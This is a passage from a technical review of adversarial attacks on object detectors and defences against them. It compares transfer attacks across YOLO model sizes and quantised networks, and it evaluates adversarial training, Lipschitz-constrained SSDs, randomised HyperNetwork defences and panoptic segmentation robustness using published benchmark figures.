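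The damage on large objects shrinks steadily as the model grows, but on small objects the tiny model loses the least accuracy. This is probably because it misses many difficult small objects even in clean photographs, and the ones it finds are easier to detect. Differences in damage between model sizes therefore partly reflect differences in accuracy on clean photographs.

Size matters much more in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, which uses five sizes of YOLOv8 as both sources and targets on COCO. The table gives the relative drop in mAP, calculated from the paper's scores, which count only boxes with confidence above 0.50.

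| Source | Nano | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean mAP) | 25.04% | 33.26% | 36.98% | 38.94% | 40.02% |
| Nano | source | 46% | 32% | 27% | 26% |
| Small | 87% | source | 55% | 47% | 44% |
| Medium | 91% | 87% | source | 66% | 62% |
| Large | 93% | 89% | 81% | source | 72% |
| Extra-large | 94% | 91% | 85% | 83% | source |
| Faster R-CNN | 85% | 79% | 72% | 66% | 65% |

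Perturbations from the extra-large model cut the nano model's accuracy by 94%, while perturbations from the nano model cut the extra-large model's accuracy by 26%. The paper concludes that larger models are more robust and also produce perturbations that transfer better. In its white-box tests too, attacking the nano model took the least distortion and attacking the extra-large model took the most.

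The conclusion about sources is doubtful because the attack has no fixed perturbation budget. It keeps adding the loss gradient inside the predicted boxes until the detector fails or the image reaches a chosen level of distortion. The paper measures distortion as

$$D = 1 - \text{NCC}(I, I'),$$

where NCC, the normalised cross-correlation, is 1 when the original image $I$ and the altered image $I'$ have the same pattern of light and dark. For one photograph of a bear, fooling the nano model took a distortion of 0.0004 and fooling the extra-large model took 0.0564, about 140 times as much. Images made against larger models may therefore do more damage simply because they carry more distortion. The paper has no random-noise test that would show how much.

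The ranking of source models also changes with the dataset. On PASCAL VOC photographs, perturbations from the nano model cut the extra-large model's mAP from 64.00% to 1.25%. The nano model was a weak source on COCO, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

There is better evidence that the smaller *targets* are more vulnerable. All the targets in a row of the table received the same altered images, so unequal distortion can't explain why the damage falls from left to right. The confidence threshold might explain part of it. If the nano model generally gives lower confidence scores, more of its correct boxes lie just above 0.50, where a slight drop in confidence removes them. Scoring the same images without the threshold would show whether it does.

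Patches provide some separate evidence that larger models are better sources of transferable attacks. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) compares 280 patches on 28 detectors, using photographs from COCO and the pedestrian dataset INRIA Person. Patches optimised on larger models transferred better, as measured by relative mAP. Unequal distortion is less of a concern here because no patch, whichever model it comes from, has a limit on how much it can change each pixel, but the result may not carry over to PGD.

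### MobileNet detectors under a feature attack

A MobileNet backbone gives little protection from TransRPN, an attack that distorts a source network's features. Li, Chang and colleagues tested three MobileNet detectors on 1,000 COCO images, with a perturbation limit of 15/255 and up to 20 attack steps. The scores are AP50, and the SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone is included for comparison.

| Target | Clean (%) | Random noise (%) | ResNet-50 source (%) | VGG16 source (%) |
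|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 42 | 41 | 31 | 16 |
| SSD, MobileNet | 34 | 33 | 23 | 11 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 37 | 35 | 16 | 4 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 40 | 38 | 17 | 5 |

Perturbations from the ResNet-50 source lower the accuracy of both SSDs by 11 points. The relative drop is 32% for the MobileNet SSD and 26% for the ResNet-50 SSD, even though the ResNet-50 SSD has the same type of backbone as the source. With VGG16 as the source, the MobileNet SSD loses fewer points than the ResNet-50 SSD (23 against 26) but a larger share of its accuracy (68% against 62%). Which detector looks safer can therefore depend on whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage of the original accuracy.

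The MobileNet YOLOs lose more than half their accuracy to attacks generated on ResNet-50 and almost 90% to those generated on VGG16. TransRPN's perturbation budget is slightly smaller than the one Lei and colleagues used, so their MobileNet detector probably held up in large part because their attack transferred less well.

A larger source wasn't better in this experiment. Sources with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 backbones all left the MobileNet SSD with 23%.

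Li, Chang and colleagues also ran every detector at 224 by 224 pixels, which removes differences in input size. At that resolution the two SSDs have similar clean scores, 24% with ResNet-50 and 22% with MobileNet. Random noise lowered these to 21% and 19%, and TransRPN with a VGG16 source lowered them to 5% and 3%. DR, an attack computed on an ImageNet classifier, lowered them to 10% and 8%. The differences between the two detectors are too small to rank them, but there is no sign that the lighter MobileNet version is safer.

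### Tiny YOLOs and camouflage patterns

*Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems* (Canady, Zhou and colleagues) compared YOLOv3 with YOLOv3-tiny on PASCAL VOC, running both at 416 pixels and measuring mAP with a confidence threshold of 0.5. TOG perturbations computed on SSD and Faster R-CNN, with a budget of 8/255, hurt the tiny model about as much as those computed on YOLO did. The full-size model withstood the SSD and Faster R-CNN perturbations better.

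The experiment doesn't include a white-box attack on the tiny model, so it can't show that foreign attacks are as dangerous to that model as white-box ones. The paper lists only YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and SSD300 as sources for its attacked datasets, so even the attacks "tailored" to YOLO were transfer attacks for YOLOv3-tiny. Training also differed, since the full model trained for 50,000 iterations and reached a clean mAP of around 45%, while the tiny models trained for 100 or 200 and reached 20% to 25%.

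Canady and colleagues also blurred the images to imitate an attack that shakes a camera's motion sensors with sound. Every version of the blur cut YOLOv3-tiny's mAP to 0%, while the full model's highest mAP was 14.3%. Blur doesn't use a gradient, so the tiny model may be fragile under almost any distortion. The Faster R-CNN versions differed much less in the same test. On average, the standard ResNet-50 version kept an mAP of 7.4%, and two MobileNet versions kept 5.7% and 6.0%.

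*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) finds no simple relationship between a detector's size and its robustness. Its clothing patterns consist of coloured cells, and the attack moves the 256 points that determine the cells' shapes while keeping the colours fixed. The attack does not limit how much a pixel may change. All the patterns were generated using one detector, YOLOv10b, and the test images show computer-generated people against new backgrounds. The paper measures the fall in average precision over ten thresholds, compared with random patterns in the same colours.

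YOLOv9e, a large model, lost the least accuracy, 18 points. The very small YOLOv12n had the next smallest drop, 27 points, but two other small models, YOLOv10s and YOLOv9s, lost the most, 51 and 50 points. The smallest model in a family starts about 20 points below the largest, and the paper attributes the small drops of some light models to these lower starting scores. YOLOv12n may therefore have lost less than most of the others partly because it had less accuracy to lose.

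### Quantised and pruned models

Engineers can also make a network lighter without changing its design. Quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of its weights. Quantisation is useful for this question because the smaller network computes almost the same function as the original.

The clearest test of transfer in both directions comes from outside vision. *AERIAL* (2026) compares 32-bit networks that decode brain signals with simulated 8-bit versions. PGD perturbations computed on an 8-bit model reduced its accuracy to 22.57%, and those computed on the 32-bit model reduced it to 22.78%. The 32-bit model's accuracy fell to 22.92% under perturbations from the 8-bit model and 22.83% under its own. The gradients of a version trained with quantisation in mind had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the 32-bit model's. A lighter network's size does not protect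 it when its gradients are that close to the original's.

The evidence from image classifiers is less consistent. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that attacks made on imitation models transfer equally well to 8-bit and full-precision networks, which contradicts earlier work. But it also reports, without reconciling the two claims, that its attack becomes less effective on full-precision models. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), patches made on a 32-bit ResNet-20 succeed more than 70% of the time on other classifiers with 2-bit precision. They also succeed 84.17% of the time on the deeper ResNet-56, so attacks made on a small network can transfer well to a larger one.

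Pruning can make a model more or less robust. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), lightly pruned ResNet classifiers withstood attacks better than the originals, except for ResNet-152. Heavier pruning reduced robustness on average.

Research on compressed detectors has concentrated on ordinary image damage. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) covers YOLO models from nano to extra-large at several precisions, which is almost the range needed to compare lighter and heavier detectors, but it tests them on noisy, blurred and compressed images. Running PGD on the same models would add the missing adversarial comparison.

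### A controlled test of size

None of the detector experiments varies size alone. The table shows which other factors each one controls.

| Experiment | Same design | Same input size | Transfer both ways | Control for distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, YOLOv3 | head only | not given | yes | random noise |
| Nguyen and colleagues, RTMDet | yes | not given | no | random noise |
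| *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, YOLOv8 | yes | not given | yes | none |
| Li, Chang and colleagues, SSD | head only | in one test | no | random noise |
| Canady and colleagues, YOLOv3 | no | yes | no | none |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | within each family | not given | no | random patterns |

A better test would train each of the five sizes of one family, such as YOLOv8, three times on the same COCO images, giving 15 detectors and 210 ordered source-target pairs. Every detector would receive the same 640 by 640 images, with perturbations computed at that size so that resizing couldn't weaken them. The attacks should include PGD on the full loss and a feature attack such as OSFD, with strict budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Running PGD for 20 iterations on 500 images would take 600,000 forward and backward passes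 across all detectors and budgets, about six times as many as attacking one detector at one budget on the full validation set.

Random noise at each budget would show how much damage comes from distortion alone. The damage specific to source $s$ on target $t$ is then

$$D_{s \to t} = \frac{m_t^{\text{noise}} - m_t^{\text{attack}}}{m_t^{\text{clean}}},$$

where $m_t$ is the target's mAP without a confidence threshold. Clean accuracy is harder to equalise, because larger models usually detect more. One solution is to include copies of the large model from earlier in training, when they were only as accurate as the finished small one. Another is to score only objects that every model finds in the clean images.

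If each size is trained more than once, one small model can be attacked with perturbations made on another. If small size protects a detector, these perturbations should do little damage, as should those from large models. If small models are damaged less only because they differ from the large source models, perturbations from another small model should do much more damage than those from a large one. The YOLOv8 results suggest a third outcome, in which small models lose more accuracy than large ones whichever source the attacker uses.

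## How much accuracy adversarial training recovers

In white-box tests, standard detectors of every size and design lose nearly all their accuracy. This may be because detection is inherently fragile, since a detector has to handle thousands of candidate boxes at once. It may also be because the detectors were trained on unaltered photographs, which don't expose them to adversarial pixel changes. If the same Faster R-CNN network keeps a useful share of its accuracy under attack after different training, its design can't be the whole cause of the collapse.

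Adversarial training, the most common defence, makes the attack part of the training. It searches for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, \theta, y) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it changes whenever they do, and training has to keep recomputing it.

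That is expensive. With ten PGD steps before every update of the weights, training takes roughly ten times as long as usual. Li, Chen and Hu used a cheaper method called free adversarial training, which relies on the fact that one backward pass can give the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation to the images and compute the detection loss.
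2. Run one backward pass to get both sets of gradients.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss.
4. Change the perturbation to raise the loss, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat on the same images, four times in all.

Training makes a quarter as many passes through the dataset, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. On PASCAL VOC, a Faster R-CNN trained this way kept an AP50 of 32.2% under attack, compared with 32.4% for one trained with ten-step PGD.

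### Earlier defences under a stronger attack

Li, Chen and Hu tested three published defences on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8/255, before proposing their own. MTD, by Zhang and Wang, trains on the larger of an object's classification and localisation losses. CWAT uses the class-weighted loss. AARD, which Dong, Wei and Lin introduced in 2022, adds a component meant to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, so that the detector can treat them differently. The table gives AP50 on clean images and under the classification attack.

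| Training | SSD, clean (%) | SSD, attacked (%) | Faster R-CNN, clean (%) | Faster R-CNN, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | | |

The AARD paper reported a score of 41.5% under the same type of attack. Li, Chen and Hu used its released code and weights and the same budget, but cut the PGD step from the whole budget to a quarter of it. The score fell to 0.7%, below the undefended SSD's. They found that AARD's extra component detected only large changes, so it missed attacks made up of several small steps. AARD's clean score of 75.4% might have been a warning, since every defence in the table that worked lowered SSD's clean score by about 20 points.

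MTD and CWAT recover some accuracy, but no more than plain adversarial training on the full detection loss. Something other than the choice of loss limited all three methods.

### Starting from a robust backbone

All of these defences started from backbones pre-trained on unaltered images. Such backbones are vulnerable to attack, and making them robust through adversarial training takes more data than detection datasets usually contain. Li, Chen and Hu therefore started with a ResNet-50 that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then ran free adversarial training on the whole detector without changing its structure, and cut the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the usual value so that it would keep what it had learned.

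The table shows AP50 on COCO, with the classification attack at 4/255. Both hardened versions were adversarially trained on COCO but started from different backbones.

| Detector | Standard, clean (%) | Standard, attacked (%) | Ordinary backbone, clean (%) | Ordinary backbone, attacked (%) | Robust backbone, clean (%) | Robust backbone, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 0.1 | 41.2 | 18.6 | 49.3 | 25.5 |
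| FCOS | 60.9 | 1.4 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 0.2 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 49.1 | 27.7 |

Under the same attack, Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of 0.1% with standard training and 25.5% with adversarial training, so the near-total collapse results from how the detector is trained. But adversarial training lowers AP50 on clean images by 13 points, and the attack still removes 48% of what remains. On COCO's stricter main score, mAP, the adversarially trained detector falls from 29.9% on clean images to 14.8% under attack, while the standard one falls from 40.5% to 0.0%. Small objects remain the hardest. The adversarially trained detector keeps 37% of its clean mAP on them, compared with 55% on large objects.

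Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers alter a share $p$ of the images, and treat AP50 as a simple average over images, which is only roughly right. The standard and hardened versions of Faster R-CNN then score equally when

$$62.2 - 62.1p = 49.3 - 23.8p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.34$. On average accuracy alone, the hardened detector is the better choice only if attackers alter more than a third of the images. With an ordinary backbone the figure is 53%. Someone who runs a self-driving car may reasonably care more about the worst case than the average.

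### Where the robustness comes from

The learning rate matters almost as much as the robust backbone. Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN with that backbone on PASCAL VOC at several learning rates, using their recipe's optimiser, AdamW.

| Starting backbone | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 (%) | Attacked AP50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector's | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
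| Robust | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

Training at the full learning rate erases nearly all the benefit of the robust backbone. Freezing the backbone preserves most of that benefit, so the robust features must come largely from ImageNet rather than from adversarial training on detection. The harm from a high learning rate also depends on the optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent, the detector still kept 29.0% at the full rate.

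Li, Chen and Hu trained a detector with an ordinary backbone ten times longer on the detection task, but its robustness levelled off well below what the recipe achieves. Better pre-training still helps. They compared two adversarially trained versions of the same ConvNeXt-T backbone, which had scored 44.4% and 48.8% under attack as ImageNet classifiers. Faster R-CNN reached an attacked AP50 of 29.8% with the first and 32.4% with the second, and nothing in these results suggests that 32% is the limit. Adversarial pre-training takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but several research groups have published robust backbones that anyone can download.

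Another experiment supports their view that a network should suppress a perturbation early. They split a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes into an early and a late half with about the same number of parameters, then adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Under PGD at 4/255, the classifier kept 38.56% accuracy when they trained the early half and 9.88% when they trained the late half. Because the experiment used a classifier, it supports the explanation for detectors only indirectly.

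### Training on a mix of attacks

Winter and colleagues report much higher scores with a simpler procedure. They fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 for 50 passes through the data (epochs) on PASCAL VOC images they had already attacked, then measured AP50 on the attacked test images from their benchmark. EBAD's budget here is 50/255, which visibly distorts the image.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean (%) | OSFD (%) | EBAD (%) |
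|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on the mixture works better overall than training on either attack alone, probably because it covers both box errors and label errors. Adding clean images reduced robustness much more than it improved clean accuracy. The detector scored 23.0% against OSFD when a quarter of the training images carried perturbations from CAA, compared with 53.0% when all of them did, while its score on clean images was about 2 points higher.

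A detector that keeps 68.9% at a cost of under 3 points of clean accuracy seems far better than one that keeps 25.5% at a cost of 13. But the two tests measure different things. Li, Chen and Hu computed their perturbations on the hardened detector itself. Winter and colleagues reused perturbations computed before the fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for the old weights, $\theta_1$ for the new ones and $\delta_0$ for a perturbation computed on the old ones, then

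$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta_0, \theta_1, y) \le \max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, \theta_1, y),$$

where the maximum covers all perturbations within the same budget. The left side is what the precomputed images test, and the right side is what a white-box attacker aims for. The gap between them could be small or enormous.

The detector trained on the mixture scores 73.7% on images altered by a weaker version of CAA, slightly more than its 73.0% on clean images. This is a clear sign that the perturbations no longer suit the new weights, because an attack computed from the new gradients would be unlikely to raise the score.

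The training also never recomputes the perturbations as the weights change, which is the step that makes adversarial training hard. The detector may have learned to cope only with the patterns that OSFD and EBAD produce against one old set of weights. AARD's collapse shows how misleading such a result can be. Running PGD and OSFD on the fine-tuned detector would show whether it also resists perturbations computed against its new weights.

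The figures do apply to one realistic situation, in which an attacker downloads the public YOLOv3 and uses it to attack a company's privately fine-tuned copy. Even then, the defence depends on the company guessing which attack will be used. A YOLOv3 trained only on Phantom Sponges, an attack that adds the same false-box pattern to every image, kept 27.3% against OSFD.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

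*LipSSD* takes a different approach and builds robustness into the network's layers. A function $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L \, \|\delta\|_2$$

for every input $x$ and change $\delta$. A small constant means that a small change to the image can't change the output much. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so keeping each layer's constant at 1 keeps the network's at 1 too. LipSSD does this for nearly all of SSD by keeping its convolutions close to orthogonal, which means that they roughly preserve the length of a signal instead of amplifying it. The final layers that predict boxes have no such limit.

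The attacker has full white-box access, but the budget is on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A 300 by 300 image has 270,000 colour values, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 3 spread evenly changes each value by

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{270{,}000}} \approx 0.0058,$$

or about 1.5/255. The attacker may also concentrate the change on a few pixels. These scores therefore can't be set beside those for a limit of 4/255 or 8/255 on each value. The table gives AP50 on PASCAL VOC. SLipSSD is a looser version that gives up some robustness for clean accuracy, and the adversarial training is Zhang and Wang's MTD.

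| Detector | Budget | Clean (%) | PGD, classification (%) | PGD, localisation (%) | TOG, mislabelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 52.0 |
| SLipSSD | 5 | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 13.6 |
| SSD, adversarial training | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 53.7 |

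At a budget of 5, adversarial training alone does much better than the looser constraint alone, with almost the same clean accuracy. Adding the constraint to adversarial training lowers accuracy by a few points against the two PGD attacks used in training, but raises it by 15 points against mislabelling, which training didn't include. It also raises accuracy against DAG from 15.1% to 20.3%. The constraint therefore seems to help most against unfamiliar attacks, where adversarial training is weakest.

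The loss of clean accuracy nearly disappears on simpler data. On KITTI, with three classes and a budget of 1, SLipSSD scores 80.0% on clean images and 53.8% under the classification attack, compared with 79.8% and 22.9% for SSD. But the images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the budget is only about 0.14/255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

*LipSSD* leaves out Faster R-CNN because the proposal stage and the pooling of features inside each box are harder to constrain. The constraint also rules out loading existing pre-trained weights, including the robust backbones that helped Faster R-CNN so much. A constrained backbone pre-trained on ImageNet might recover some of the lost accuracy on PASCAL VOC.

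### Patches and detectors that keep changing

Adversarial training on whole-image perturbations sometimes also protects against printed patterns. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images of computer-generated people wearing AdvTexture, a clothing pattern that hides the wearer. A standard Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 0.2%, and one adversarially trained with the robust-backbone recipe had 30.5%. The paper's own method, which also adds patches to about half the objects during training, raised the score to 60.2%. It divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, while a faint perturbation of up to 4/255 covers the rest of the image.

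The protection is unreliable on other detectors, so robustness to PGD is a poor predictor of robustness to patches. DN-DETR, adversarially trained only on whole-image perturbations, scored 0.0% against AdvTexture. The same training lowered FCOS's score against a different printed patch from 53.9% to 29.9%.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, avoid training on attacks altogether. They try to make every attack a transfer attack by replacing the detector before an attacker can study it. A second network, called a HyperNetwork, turns random noise into small changes to the detector's weights. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, the new weights are

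$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that the HyperNetwork generates. Thin matrices need far fewer numbers than a full set of weights, which cuts the HyperNetwork for a small YOLO from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. The same noise also decides how the system shuffles the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image, so every generated detector sees a differently scrambled picture. The system runs several such detectors on each frame and combines their results with those of the original.

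Here the attacker can place a visible patch in the scene but can't alter the camera's digital image. The attacker also knows everything about the defence except the random noise. Wu and colleagues filmed a stop sign with a printed patch from an approaching car. Against a Faster R-CNN with a MobileNetV3 backbone, the patch succeeded in 63.5% of frames. With the defence running continuously, it succeeded in 9.0% to 9.8%, depending on the number of detectors. Another mode saves computation by starting the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes, and it reduced the success rate to between 7.1% and 13.7%.

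On clean COCO images, continuous protection lowered this detector's AP50 from 25.2% to about 22.2%. The starting score is less than half the 52.5% in PyTorch's release notes, so the detector may be a different or poorly configured version. The results still show that randomisation can protect a light Faster R-CNN from a patch, but they don't measure protection against PGD on every pixel. An attack like OSFD, which transfers well between quite different detectors, might also work on many of the generated detectors.

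Wu and colleagues used a small YOLO to test attackers who optimise against the defence. A patch made on the original detector succeeded 19.5% of the time against the defended system. An attacker with access to the HyperNetwork raised this to 25.7% by optimising over two generated detectors, but optimising over ten lowered it to 15.3%. More detectors should give the attacker more information about the defence, and the patch made with ten also succeeded only 22.2% of the time on the undefended detector, down from 62.1%, so the optimisation probably failed. A better-tuned attack may do more damage.

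The defence also needs computing power that small devices may lack. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, a single small YOLO processes 66.9 frames per second. Continuous protection with ten generated detectors cuts this to 5.4 frames per second. The lighter mode averages 13.9 under attack and causes almost no slowdown otherwise.

### The same pattern in segmentation

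Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class and, for things that one can count, also says which object the pixel belongs to. The usual score is panoptic quality. For each class it is

$$\text{PQ} = \text{SQ} \times \text{RQ},$$

where SQ is the average overlap between correctly matched regions and RQ measures how many regions the model finds without false alarms. The final score averages over the classes.

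Li, Chen and Hu attacked PanopticFPN, a segmentation model with a ResNet-50 backbone, on COCO at 4/255. Their PGD attack on the classification loss cut a standard model's panoptic quality to 1.5%. An earlier attack by Daza and colleagues had cut it only to 12.3%, so here too a weak attack had made a model look more robust than it was. After adversarial training with the robust-backbone recipe, panoptic quality under the stronger attack was 20.6%. Daza and colleagues had reported 15.9% for their own hardened model under their weaker attack, so the gap between the two hardened models would probably be wider if both faced the stronger one.

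Most of the recovery comes from detecting regions correctly again. Under attack, RQ rises from 2.4% for the standard model to 26.1% for the adversarially trained one, while SQ rises from 48.4% to 72.6%. Similarly, the attack on Faster R-CNN mainly caused missed objects and false boxes. PanopticFPN extends Mask R-CNN and uses the same kind of feature pyramid as Faster R-CNN, so this result shows the pattern in a related task but not in a very different design.
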